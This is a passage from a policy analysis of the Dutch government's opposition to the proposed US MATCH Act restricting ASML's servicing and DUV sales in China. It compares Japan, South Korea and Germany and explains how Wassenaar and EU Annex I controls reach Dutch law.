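Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American officials had asked ASML to halt certain shipments to China shortly before the Dutch government partially revoked the company's export licence. Case-by-case review doesn't protect against this kind of pressure. It may make lobbying easier, since a foreign government can object to one customer at a time and no minister has to defend a change in the law.

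The steps the Dutch government has declined to take are the best evidence of its independence from Washington. Four years after the United States imposed its servicing ban, the Netherlands still has no general ban on servicing. It has not named China in its rules or adopted a policy of refusing all applications, and it did not put the NXT:1965i on its list. If the government were merely copying Washington after a delay, it would have done at least some of these things by now.

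These decisions suggest that the United States has strongly influenced what the Netherlands controls but has had less influence on how strictly it controls it. Ministers can still call the policy independent if they mean that they had the final say. On 23 June 2026 Sjoerdsma said that cross-border cooperation had to be voluntary and that coercion was very hard to justify (Nieuws.nl, *Sjoerdsma hekelt plannen VS voor nieuwe exportbeperkingen ASML*, "Sjoerdsma criticises US plans for new ASML export restrictions", 2026). This makes past cooperation sound more voluntary than it was, because in 2024 the Netherlands took over a control that Washington had already imposed on Dutch machines. The MATCH Act would make such pressure a standing rule with a deadline.

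ASML has its own reason to prefer Dutch restrictions to American ones. China has issued a decree against foreign laws that apply outside their own country and, according to Sjoerdsma, plans to list organisations and people that help enforce them. China could put ASML on that list if the company stopped servicing machines there to comply with an American law. But if the Dutch government had refused a licence for Dutch parts, ASML could say it was obeying the law of the country it exports from. China might still retaliate, but it would have less justification under the decree.

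### Lobbying in Washington

The Dutch campaign began before the bill had made much progress. Prime Minister Jetten, the foreign minister and Sjoerdsma raised the bill with the Americans in the spring, while accompanying the king and queen on a visit to the United States. Alongside the government's complaint about foreign laws, they argued that broad restrictions could reduce chip equipment companies' sales, weaken their market position and make trade and investment less predictable.

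Sjoerdsma met US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress on 23 June. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that this was the second time in a short period that Dutch ministers had gone to Washington about the bill. In an interview carried by The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs*, Sjoerdsma called it "exceptional" for him to take his concerns to Congress. Earlier agreements on export controls had come from talks between governments, but this time Congress was writing the rule, so an understanding with Lutnick might not be enough.

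He also argued on practical grounds that export controls work best when countries cooperate out of conviction. The United States would depend on Dutch officials to examine applications, check who the buyers were and investigate suspicious shipments. A reluctant government could adopt the rule Washington wanted but put little effort into enforcing it. This is a better argument against coercion than against stricter controls, because a government could also be persuaded to enforce a strict rule well.

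For several months the government seemed to expect a deal. In September, Jetten was confident that the two sides could reach a compromise (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten*, 2026). In November, Sjoerdsma still spoke of good progress (Darroch, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, 2026).

Then a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese espionage and the smuggling of AI chips increased support in Congress for tougher controls. Stricter rules on ASML would not have stopped the smuggling of finished Nvidia chips, but the scandal made a bill about China and chips harder to oppose, and the Dutch government could do little about that. On 18 November Stanciuc reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had called measures that reach beyond a country's borders "unacceptable between partners".

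### Joining Pax Silica

While it was fighting the bill, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to make members less dependent on China for raw materials, chips and other products that AI requires. The first signatories included Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands took part as a "non-signing partner" at first, and Sjoerdsma signed during his June visit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win*.

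Joining the pact is consistent with opposing the MATCH Act because Pax Silica is not binding. Members choose how to cooperate and keep control of their own laws, which is close to the arrangement Sjoerdsma says he wants for export controls. The pact also deals with dependence on Chinese supplies, a problem the Netherlands had just experienced with Nexperia.

Darroch explains that the Dutch government also hoped signing would convince Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that more restrictions on ASML were unnecessary. This does not seem to have worked, since the bill appeared in both drafts of the defence legislation less than six months later. The non-binding signature was a weak signal because it committed the Netherlands to nothing on the two issues that bothered Congress most, servicing and sales of immersion machines. It also did not distinguish the Netherlands from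 Japan, which had signed at the start and faced the same bill.

Tom's Hardware also raises the concern that members may be replacing dependence on China with dependence on the United States. ASML already depends on the United States because its machines contain American technology. This dependence predates the pact, which did not protect the Netherlands from it.

### What parliament and ASML want

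Parliament debated the bill on 26 November. Sjoerdsma called the matter one of "national interest" and said the bill would have major consequences for ASML and the rest of the EU, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026). Hoogeveen then proposed a motion urging Congress not to pass the bill "in this form". The motion stated that the Netherlands shared American security concerns and already had a very strict export policy, and it objected specifically to the ban on maintaining machines ASML had delivered.

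Almost every party at the debate signed the motion, from the Socialist Party on the left to Hoogeveen's JA21 on the right, including Sjoerdsma's D66, the conservative-liberal VVD and the Christian Democrats. Nieuws.nl's *Kamer roept Amerikaans Congres op om Match Act niet aan te nemen* (2026) ("Parliament calls on US Congress not to pass the Match Act") reported that only Raymond de Roon of the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, did not sign. His missing signature does not show that the PVV supports the bill. Klever, who introduced the Dutch extensions of 2024 and 2025, was a PVV minister, while Schreinemacher belonged to the VVD, so ministers from parties with very different worldviews have run much the same export policy.

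The phrase "in this form" left room for a compromise. A party could sign the motion because it rejected any American control over Dutch exports, or because it disliked the servicing ban but would accept a narrower bill. The broad majority shows that Dutch politicians opposed the bill as written, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would accept instead.

ASML opposes the bill for different reasons. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would push Chinese competitors to develop their own tools faster. The company also told Dutch MPs that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, according to Stan. Both warnings would apply equally to a ban imposed by the Dutch government. In early December, JPMorgan cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because it expected Chinese demand for the older machines to dry up under the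 bill.

The Dutch government and ASML both oppose the MATCH Act, but their interests could diverge. If Washington offered to let The Hague make every licensing decision in return for much stricter Dutch rules, ministers could present the result as a victory for sovereignty, but ASML would still lose the sales. If Congress instead kept the US claim of authority over Dutch exports but exempted most of the machines China buys, ASML might be content, while the government's main legal objection would remain.

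Sjoerdsma sometimes blurs this difference. On 7 December he said that Dutch companies "decide for themselves which countries they do and do not export to", according to Darroch. This is not true of any machine on the Dutch list. ASML cannot export an NXT:1980i to China without permission from Sjoerdsma's ministry, and it has not been free to sell EUV machines there at any point in the dispute. His claim that the Netherlands decides its own export policy is easier to defend.

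### Letters to Congress and support from Europe

In early December parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress. Its foreign trade committee warned that the bill would replace partnership with coercion, Nieuws.nl reported on 3 December in *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) ("Dutch parliament asks US to stop ASML export restrictions"). The committee also stressed how much the Dutch and American chip industries depend on each other. That is true, but it does not clearly help the Dutch case. American chip companies need ASML's machines, which gives the Netherlands some influence, but ASML also needs American parts, which makes the threat in the bill credible.

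Jetten announced a day later that the cabinet would send its own letter. He said several European countries had shown solidarity and wanted to act together, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) ("Cabinet warns US about ASML restrictions"). ABC News reported that he also promised to do "whatever it takes" to persuade the Americans and find a common solution. The European Commission supported the Dutch view. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them unilaterally.

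European support makes it harder for Washington to treat the dispute as a Dutch attempt to protect one company. It also fits the Dutch government's claim that its principles come from EU law. But expressions of solidarity require little of other countries. The EU would have given Congress a stronger warning by saying how it would respond if the bill passed. Sjoerdsma told parliament in June that EU law offers several ways to soften the effects of foreign laws, but he would not speculate about using any of them.

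On 8 December the Dutch government briefly had reason to hope that the MATCH Act would be delayed. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said that the bill was too broad, needed amendments and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Later that day the House and Senate released their draft defence bills, and both included the act. Sjoerdsma cut short a trade mission in the Gulf and arrived in Washington on 9 December for a two-day visit. He told reporters there that he put the chance of the act passing at more than 90 per cent, according to Nieuws.nl's *Sjoerdsma* (2026).

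The cabinet had already begun preparing for that outcome in November, according to Quell. If the bill becomes law, the Netherlands will have 150 days to decide whether to adopt the countrywide control itself. Doing so would keep licensing decisions in The Hague but end country neutrality and case-by-case review for Chinese buyers. If the Netherlands kept its current rules, the United States would apply American ones to Dutch machines.

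## How Japan, South Korea and Germany differ from the Netherlands

If trade exposure decides policy, the governments with the most to lose in China should have the loosest controls and object most to American ones. Three other US allies offer a test because their stakes differ. Japanese companies sell chipmaking tools to Chinese fabs, as Dutch companies do. South Korea's two big memory makers own fabs in China and have to keep them equipped. German companies make parts for ASML's machines.

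### Japan's export controls

Japan's controls on chipmaking tools took effect in July 2023, less than two months before the first Dutch list. Both followed the same talks with Washington, and neither names China. Japanese exporters need a licence to send a listed tool to any country. One bulk licence can cover many shipments to friendly countries, but each sale to China needs its own licence.

Japan sorts buyers by location before any official reviews them, so identical etching tools going to South Korea and Shanghai fall under the same rule but require different paperwork. This makes the system less neutral in practice than its wording suggests.

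According to CSIS, Japan and the Netherlands have taken significant and often discreet steps against advanced Chinese fabs. Both governments wanted to satisfy Washington without provoking Beijing. Dutch ministers gave up much of that discretion in 2026 by campaigning openly against the MATCH Act. Tokyo has more reason to stay discreet, because its relations with Beijing were already much worse.

### Why backfill worries Japan more

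A Dutch export control can keep a machine out of China because ASML's immersion scanners have few substitutes. Most Japanese toolmakers have strong competitors abroad, so a Japanese control may only change who supplies the machine. If Japan alone refused to sell an etching tool to a fab in Shanghai, the fab could buy a Chinese one, or an American one if US rules allowed the sale.

Japan therefore has reasons both for and against matching American rules. Identical rules would stop American companies from taking orders that Tokyo Electron had given up. But Tokyo Electron has also gained from the differences between the rules, and it would lose most of the sales it makes to Chinese companies that Washington has restricted if the rules were identical.

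An agreement among allies would not bind Chinese toolmakers. A fab that has spent months adjusting its process to a Chinese etching tool has little reason to switch back to a Japanese one, even if Japan later relaxes its controls. Japan should therefore prefer joint controls on tools that China cannot yet make, such as lithography tools, and be wary of joint controls on the rest. The Netherlands would bear most of the cost of controls on lithography.

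Japan would also lose service income under the MATCH Act, though probably less than the Act's supporters suggest. ChinaTalk says that servicing tools in China brings in as much as 25 per cent of an allied company's income. ASML earns that share from servicing machines worldwide, and only about 4 per cent of its total sales come from servicing them in China. The figure looks too high for Tokyo Electron as well. China accounts for around 40 per cent of its revenue, and more than half of that would have to come from servicing to reach 25 per cent of the total.

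The Japanese company Gigaphoton has a direct commercial interest in Dutch scanners. It makes excimer lasers, the light sources in DUV machines, and these lasers wear out and need replacing. ChinaTalk finds the bill unclear on whether Gigaphoton and its American competitor Cymer could still deliver lasers to a Chinese fab once ASML's engineers were barred from it. That would depend on how Japan wrote its own controls, or on how strictly Washington enforced American ones. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might fill some of the gap.

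### Chinese pressure on Japan

Relations between China and Japan broke down in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military could intervene if China used force against Taiwan. China has since restricted both imports from Japan and exports to it.

In February 2026 China imposed export controls on several Japanese organisations, including a shipbuilding company in the Mitsubishi Heavy Industries group, limiting what they can buy. On 29 June it added 20 more to its control list for dual-use goods and another 20 to a watch list, according to *China includes 20 Japanese entities on watch list* (Liu, Ding and Xing, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times. The Chinese commerce ministry said it could not verify who would finally use the goods sent to the companies on the watch list, or for what. The article names military research centres, the engineering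 company Mitsui E&S and a drone maker, among others, but no maker of chipmaking equipment.

Other Chinese measures limit what Japan can sell. Since September, Chinese companies importing dichlorosilane from Japan have had to leave a cash deposit with customs. Fabs use the chemical to lay down thin films of silicon. The deposit is up to 99.2 per cent of the import's value, according to Chan and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports*. China calls this a provisional measure against unfairly cheap imports. Tokyo protested and promised to "respond appropriately".

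Japan is the leading producer of the ultrapure grade that chips require, so the deposits also burden Chinese fabs. Beijing evidently accepted this, perhaps because it also wants to help Chinese producers of the chemical.

China took these steps over Taiwan and, officially, over unfair pricing, so they are poor evidence of how it would punish Japan for copying American chip controls. They could make Tokyo more willing to adopt the controls, because it has less goodwill with China left to protect, or less willing, because it knows how many of its industries China can hurt.

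The Netherlands still has a working relationship with China to preserve. In late November its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, visited Beijing and agreed to a joint declaration supporting continued talks on semiconductors and export controls. The next day Sjoerdsma told parliament that he opposed the MATCH Act's reach beyond US borders, according to *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), another Global Times article.

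### What the United States allows at Korean fabs in China

South Korean companies make some chipmaking tools, including thermal-compression bonders, which join stacked memory chips and which the MATCH Act would cover. But South Korea has more at stake in finished chips. In China, Samsung makes NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. These fabs depend on American equipment, so the United States can restrict them without asking South Korea to change any law.

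At first, the United States let suppliers send most American tools to foreign-owned fabs in China without a licence, because the fabs were "validated end-users". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) announced the end of this arrangement in August 2025. The bureau intended to approve licences that let the companies run their existing fabs, but not licences to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It pointed out that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege.

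The change took effect on 31 December 2025. The bureau estimated in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) that it would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. Washington then avoided much of that paperwork by granting annual licences. Cao (2025) reported in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* that Taiwan's TSMC had received one for its Nanjing fab, allowing suppliers to deliver controlled items without each applying separately. Samsung and SK Hynix received theirs for 2026 at about the same time.

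| | Until the end of 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of permission | Standing exemption | Licence renewed each year |
| Equipment allowed | Most American tools | Certain tools, with limits on quantity |
| Running existing lines | Allowed | Allowed |
| Expanding or upgrading | Possible for most tools without a licence | Generally refused |

Washington had still not issued the permits for 2027 by 9 December 2026, according to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]* (roughly, "US restricts Chinese fabs and presses for local investment, deepening Samsung's and SK's dilemma"). The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs from its new restrictions, but the companies would still need their annual licences.

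A semiconductor expert told 권 that the Korean fabs in China do not make the most advanced chips, but make a great many and need regular upgrades to bring down costs. A fab that can only replace worn-out tools can keep producing, but its competitors' costs fall further below its own each year. The licence terms could therefore gradually push Samsung and SK Hynix out of China, even if Washington renewed the licences every December.

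Samsung and SK Hynix need permission from China as well as the United States to equip their Chinese fabs, and both governments now decide each year what the fabs may install. China's rule that fabs must buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers would make foreign scanners harder to import, but CSIS says both companies have received one-year waivers for foreign DUV machines.

### The Dalian expansion and the New York factory

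In 2020, SK Hynix agreed to buy Intel's Dalian fab for $9 billion. By 2026, the company had empty clean-room space there and wanted to fill it with American tools. It proposed to use the extra revenue to help pay for two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, which its American subsidiary Solidigm would build for about $45 billion.

This put two American goals in conflict. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that Washington wants foreign companies to build fabs in the United States while restricting the Chinese operations that help pay for them. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and his under-secretary Jeffrey Kessler seemed enthusiastic about the New York plants when they met Solidigm's executives in August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). But Kessler would not agree to allow more American tools to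 be used to expand or upgrade a fab in China. The Treasury would also have had to waive its limits on American investment abroad, and it was waiting for the Commerce Department to decide.

Solidigm still had no licence after nearly ten meetings with officials. It dropped the New York site on 4 December, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration. One of Reuters' sources also mentioned a slowdown in the NAND market, where prices had fallen across all product lines in November. The missing licences were probably not the only reason for dropping the site, although Solidigm had made the project conditional on them.

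SK Hynix offered to invest far more in the United States than ASML could lose in China in a year, and the Commerce Department still would not promise the tools. That should discourage a Dutch government hoping to trade investment or cooperation for a milder MATCH Act. The refusal also suggests that American officials will sometimes accept an economic cost at home to keep tools out of China, which makes their demands on allies look less like disguised commercial policy.

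### How Seoul has responded

South Korea's position is awkward because its companies could gain from tighter controls on their Chinese competitors, CXMT in DRAM and YMTC in NAND, which need foreign equipment to catch up. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (roughly, "MATCH Act burdens Samsung's and SK's Chinese fabs but slows CXMT and YMTC"), expected the bill to make production in China harder for the Korean companies but help them keep their hold on the memory market. The text released six days later exempts their existing fabs, so they could get much of the benefit with less of the burden.

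Other disputes with Washington give Seoul reason to be cautious. The US trade representative says South Korean policies to expand production create overcapacity, and is pursuing tariffs in response. Samsung and SK Hynix have said little in public about the tariffs or the controls. The expert quoted by 권 thinks the government should speak for them and remind Washington how much American AI companies rely on Korean chips.

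In April 2026 South Korea's trade and industry ministry held its first trade-security dialogue with companies so that it could raise their concerns in trade negotiations, according to the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. This approach is much quieter than Sjoerdsma's trips to Congress, and it suits South Korea because the country's main request is for a licence that American officials can refuse without explanation.

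### Germany's stake in ASML's machines

German parts reach Chinese fabs mostly inside Dutch machines. A ban on immersion DUV sales to China would put orders at risk for Zeiss, whose optics are in every scanner. Trumpf has less to lose because its lasers are for EUV machines, which ASML already cannot sell to China.

Whether Dutch or German officials would enforce a control on components depends on where Zeiss ships its optics. Zeiss can send them to ASML without an export licence because goods move freely within the EU, and Dutch officials then decide whether ASML may export the finished scanner. If Zeiss sent a replacement lens straight from Germany to Shanghai, German officials would be responsible. Germany applies the EU's common control list, but the control on the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i is a Dutch national one. If the Netherlands stopped exports of parts for those models, Washington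 would probably want Germany to do the same, even though few fabs could fit a lens without ASML's help.

Germany has sided with the Netherlands. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch objections to the MATCH Act at a meeting of EU trade ministers in Brussels on 30 November, according to 이 (2026), in *EU, 美 대중 반도체 장비 수출 통제 'MATCH 법안'에 공동 반발* (roughly, "EU jointly opposes US MATCH Act"), which cites Politico. Four days earlier, Sjoerdsma had said he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop the bill. If the bill passes, Sjoerdsma will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU, according to Ma.

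Germany has another reason to care about the outcome, because its carmakers could run short of parts, as they did during the Nexperia affair, if China retaliated against the Netherlands for obeying American rules. CSIS warns that member states' control over their own export licensing leaves a single country open to retaliation, but that country's neighbours can suffer too.

### How well exposure predicts policy

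| Country | What it sells | What it has most reason to fear | Main controls on its companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Lost DUV sales and service; American control of Dutch licences | Dutch list since September 2023, and the EU list |
| Japan | Etching, deposition, cleaning, coating and lithography tools | Orders lost to rivals; more Chinese retaliation | Japanese list since July 2023 |
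| South Korea | Memory chips, many of them made in China; some tools | Losing US permission to equip its Chinese fabs | Annual US licences for those fabs |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for ASML | Fewer orders from ASML; shortages of Chinese parts | EU list |

Whether exposure to China explains why Japan introduced its controls slightly earlier than the Netherlands depends on how exposure is measured. Tokyo Electron makes a larger share of its sales in China than ASML does, which would suggest that Japan should have acted later. But Tokyo Electron's sales to China are smaller relative to the national economy. Its total sales in the year to March 2025 were about 2.4 trillion yen, or 0.4 per cent of Japanese GDP, and its sales to China were less than 0.2 per cent of GDP. ASML's sales to China equal about 0.9 per cent of Dutch GDP. Sales as a share of GDP are probably the better predictor of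 policy, since a government has to answer for the whole economy. However, choosing the measure after seeing the result makes the argument hard to disprove, particularly with so few countries.

Security may also explain Japan's position. Japan relies on the United States for its defence, and a war over Taiwan would be close to its islands. Slowing China's military technology therefore matters more to Japan than to the Netherlands, and an open quarrel with Washington would be riskier. Dependence on American protection does not fully explain the difference, because the Netherlands and Germany rely on it too. CSIS says European governments may fear that Washington would withhold weapons or intelligence if they did not comply, but several still backed the Dutch in November. Japan's closeness to Taiwan may matter more than its alliance with the United States.

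South Korea fits the exposure argument only if exposure includes losses the United States could impose. Seoul has negotiated quietly, although South Korean companies' investments in China would suggest loud opposition to American controls. Quiet negotiation makes sense because Washington decides what equipment those companies can install in their Chinese factories, and because the MATCH Act would hurt their Chinese competitors more than it would hurt them.

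Germany's economic exposure to the controls explains part of its position, though it has risked little so far by supporting the Dutch. Exposure explains less about Portugal or Sweden, which have none of the leading toolmakers. Their governments may object in principle to American authority over European exports, or may want Dutch support in a later dispute of their own. A vote on EU countermeasures would be a harder test of support for the Dutch, since every member could then face American retaliation.

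Domestic law may also limit what allies can do. CSIS argues plausibly that a binding new arrangement on DUV equipment would need long legislative work in Japan and the Netherlands, which would be difficult to finish in the 150 days that the MATCH Act allows. The Netherlands introduced its own controls on immersion machines in 2023, however, so CSIS goes too far when it says that neither country can act alone to control items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary regime for agreeing on export control lists.

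## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the route from its list into Dutch law

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries on which arms and dual-use goods their governments should control. Its list includes EUV machines but not immersion DUV machines, and all members, including Russia, must agree before an item is added. The Netherlands has nevertheless required licences for its most accurate immersion machines since 2023, using a power that EU law leaves to member states. The Arrangement has more influence on how widely other countries adopt a Dutch control than on whether the Netherlands can impose one, though the EU rules built around its list limit what the Dutch government can do about servicing.

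### From CoCom to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc and China through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Members agreed on a common list, and a government needed every other member's consent before it could let a company sell a listed item to a communist country. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union broke up.

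Under rules like CoCom's, American officials could veto the sale of a listed immersion machine to Shanghai. The MATCH Act would give them a similar power. But CoCom's veto was mutual, so the Dutch government could also have used it to block an American company's export of an etching tool. The bill would give the Netherlands no say over American exports.

Governments negotiated CoCom's successor in Wassenaar, a town near The Hague. The first plenary meeting, in Vienna in April 1996, adjourned because members could not agree on every issue, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history. The 33 founding members approved the basic text in July, and the regime began work that September. Russia was a founding member, but China has never joined.

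The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) gives its purpose as promoting "transparency and greater responsibility" in transfers of arms and dual-use goods, so that no country builds up a destabilising stock of them. The Arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states and should not impede "bona fide civil transactions". Each government decides for itself whether to license an export. Members tell one another about certain refusals, but a refusal by one does not oblige the others to refuse.

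| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The Soviet bloc and China | No named country |
| Russia | A target, as part of the Soviet Union | A founding member |
| China | A target | Not a member |
| Adding an item to the list | All members must agree | All members must agree |
| Selling a listed item | Other members could veto the sale to a target country | The exporter's own government decides |
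| Legal form | Informal agreement | Informal agreement |

A Wassenaar member can veto a change to the Arrangement's control list but not another country's sale. Russia can keep immersion machines off the list, but the Dutch government can still refuse to export them. The United States cannot use the Arrangement to block a sale that the Dutch government approves.

### From a proposal to a Dutch licence

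An item normally reaches Dutch law in six steps:

1. A member proposes a technical description of the item. Proposals, and what members say about them, are confidential.
2. Government specialists in the Experts Group negotiate the wording.
3. The General Working Group reviews the result, and the plenary, which usually meets in Vienna around the start of December, adopts it if no member objects.
4. The European Commission adds the item to Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, the common list that binds every member state.
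5. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, have two months to object.
6. The new Annex I takes effect, and a Dutch company that wants to export the item needs a licence.

The first three steps are based on *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the US non-profit NTI. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Commission’s delegated Regulation updating Annex I* describes the next two. In the last step, the company applies to Dutch customs and the trade minister decides on the application.

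The Netherlands chairs the Experts Group, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The chair may help shape a proposal, but under a consensus rule it cannot override another member's objection.

Changes agreed at a Wassenaar plenary can take more than 11 months to reach EU law. In December 2025, the plenary changed the entry for ceramic composites, which are heat-resistant materials used in aerospace. The EU's next update, which added composites reinforced with the mineral mullite, took effect on 20 November 2026, just over 11 months later. The changes agreed in December 2024 also took more than 11 months to reach Annex I. These figures exclude the time experts spent on the wording before each plenary.

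In her March 2023 letter to the Dutch parliament, published in the government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023) ("Arms export policy") series, Schreinemacher described the step from Wassenaar to Annex I as automatic. The Commission still has to write a regulation, which the European Parliament or the Council could reject. But the EU has committed to keeping Annex I in line with the export control regimes, so rejection is unlikely.

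Other countries copy the list in their own ways. For example, the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) combines Wassenaar entries with purely British ones.

Once an item is in Annex I, member states must require a licence to export it, but they can still approve the sale. In 2024 they authorised dual-use exports worth 77.6 billion euros and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with 25 per cent of that value. Both the Arrangement and EU law therefore allowed the Netherlands to license an EUV machine for China in 2018 and then let the licence expire.

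### What a government can do without consensus

Schreinemacher told parliament in March 2023 that the Netherlands would propose its new controls to the other Wassenaar members. She thought international controls would be most effective but saw little chance of consensus because Russia could block it. The government therefore prepared a national list at the same time.

Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state ban the export of an item that is not in Annex I, or require a licence for it, on grounds of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other member states, but it does not need their approval. To meet the public security condition, the Dutch government argued in its 2023 order that the machines help to make chips for advanced weapons. The Dutch law firm Kneppelhout (2023) quotes the order's explanation that uncontrolled exports have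 "implications for public security interests, including international peace and stability".

The Commission then publishes the national list. Article 10 lets other member states apply that list to particular exports, but it does not extend the Dutch rule to the whole EU. For example, a dealer in Poland might want to sell a used NXT:1980i to a fab in Shanghai. The machine is on the Dutch list, but Poland has reported no national controls under Article 9. If Polish officials think the machine could end up in a use that threatens public security, they can notify the dealer, who then needs a Polish licence. If they don't, the dealer can ship the machine without one.

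Nobody had used Article 10 before 2023, and Schreinemacher doubted that many governments would. Few countries have this equipment, so most had no immediate reason to require a licence for it. VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023) reported that the first published compilation of national control lists contained only the Dutch and Spanish ones. By July 2026 Finland had joined the Netherlands and Spain, according to Lester.

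Many more governments have used Article 9. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) lists measures under it reported by 19 of the 27 members. About half have only given themselves a general power to control more goods, but nine name particular products. Latvia controls air guns and night sights. Lithuania bans dozens of kinds of goods, including ball bearings, microphones and chipmaking machines, from leaving the EU by road across its borders.

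### Deadlock after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made consensus harder to reach. Western governments were trying to cut Russia off from advanced technology, but any addition to the Wassenaar list still needed Russia's consent. The plenary that December was the first since 2019 because of the pandemic. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes work on the lists only as having "progressed". The statements for the next three years all report that members "updated and improved" the lists.

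The regime still functions. In December 2025 members revised the entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The chair's statement mentions no chipmaking equipment. Members scheduled the next plenary for December 2026, with South Korea in the chair.

In the memorandum for its 2025 update of Annex I, the European Commission (2025) said members had agreed on few changes in 2024 because of "the behaviour of Russia". Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025), an article from a Dutch organisation for the technology sector, says Russia repeatedly vetoes new technologies. Outsiders can't check how often, because the proposals are confidential. The public record does not show whether Russia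 blocked a Dutch proposal on immersion machines, or whether the Netherlands decided one was not worth putting to a vote.

### Similar national lists

Several governments responded by adopting similar controls separately. For example, the Dutch and German rules on dry etching tools, which use gases or plasma, both cover tools that etch silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Both also cover tools with a certain type of pulsed power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated or cooled zones. The two ministries are unlikely to have chosen all these numbers independently.

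The Dutch version took effect in December 2024, along with controls on quantum computers, AI chips and some 3D printers. The Dutch government's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024) ("Regulation on additional controls under the Dual-Use Regulation") explains the hurry partly by the fact that other EU countries already had similar measures, and the government wanted companies across the EU to compete on equal terms as soon as possible. Controls in one country had become a reason for another to adopt them, without a decision by the Wassenaar members.

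Countries with similar control lists can still require licences for different exports. The German rule on etching tools exempts exports to close partners named in the EU regulation, including the United States and Japan. The Dutch rule required a licence for every destination outside the EU, but the government issued a general licence for certain countries, so exporters to those countries did not have to apply for each sale.

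### How the EU listed items that Wassenaar had not

In 2025 the EU turned many of these national controls into common ones without waiting for Russia to agree. The Commission needed a legal argument for this because its power to amend Annex I depends on commitments that member states have accepted in international regimes.

On 23 May 2025, the EU member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further controls, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission adopted the new list in September, and it took effect on 15 November. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) confirms that the additions included items on which the international regimes could not agree unanimously but EU members could.

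The item numbers show where the lithography entries came from. Entry 3B001, whose K value excludes immersion machines, comes from Wassenaar, while entry 3B501, whose K value includes them, belongs to a new series for the extra items. The Dutch government published a table in the Staatscourant for converting existing licences from the old national numbers to the new ones. Customs converted the licences automatically, so ASML did not have to reapply.

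| Date | What happened to the most accurate immersion machines | Exports that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Schreinemacher announced the control | None under this control |
| 1 September 2023 | The Dutch order took effect | From the Netherlands |
| Autumn 2023 | The Commission published the Dutch list | From the Netherlands, and from any other member that used Article 10 |
| 23 May 2025 | All EU members accepted further commitments | No change |
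| 15 November 2025 | The new Annex I took effect | From all 27 members |

The Dutch control took more than 26 months to become an EU control. Baker McKenzie (2023) noted press reports that the Dutch wrote their list with EU adoption in mind, and the EU has since adopted much of it.

The legal argument has a weak point because the Arrangement as a whole had not agreed to the extra items, and Cyprus, an EU member state, does not belong to the Arrangement. An exporter could argue in court that a promise among EU governments is not a commitment made in an international regime. The new regulation's introduction supports that view by describing decisions about the list as belonging to "the framework of internationally agreed dual-use controls". But every member state had accepted the controls, and neither Parliament nor the Council stopped them.

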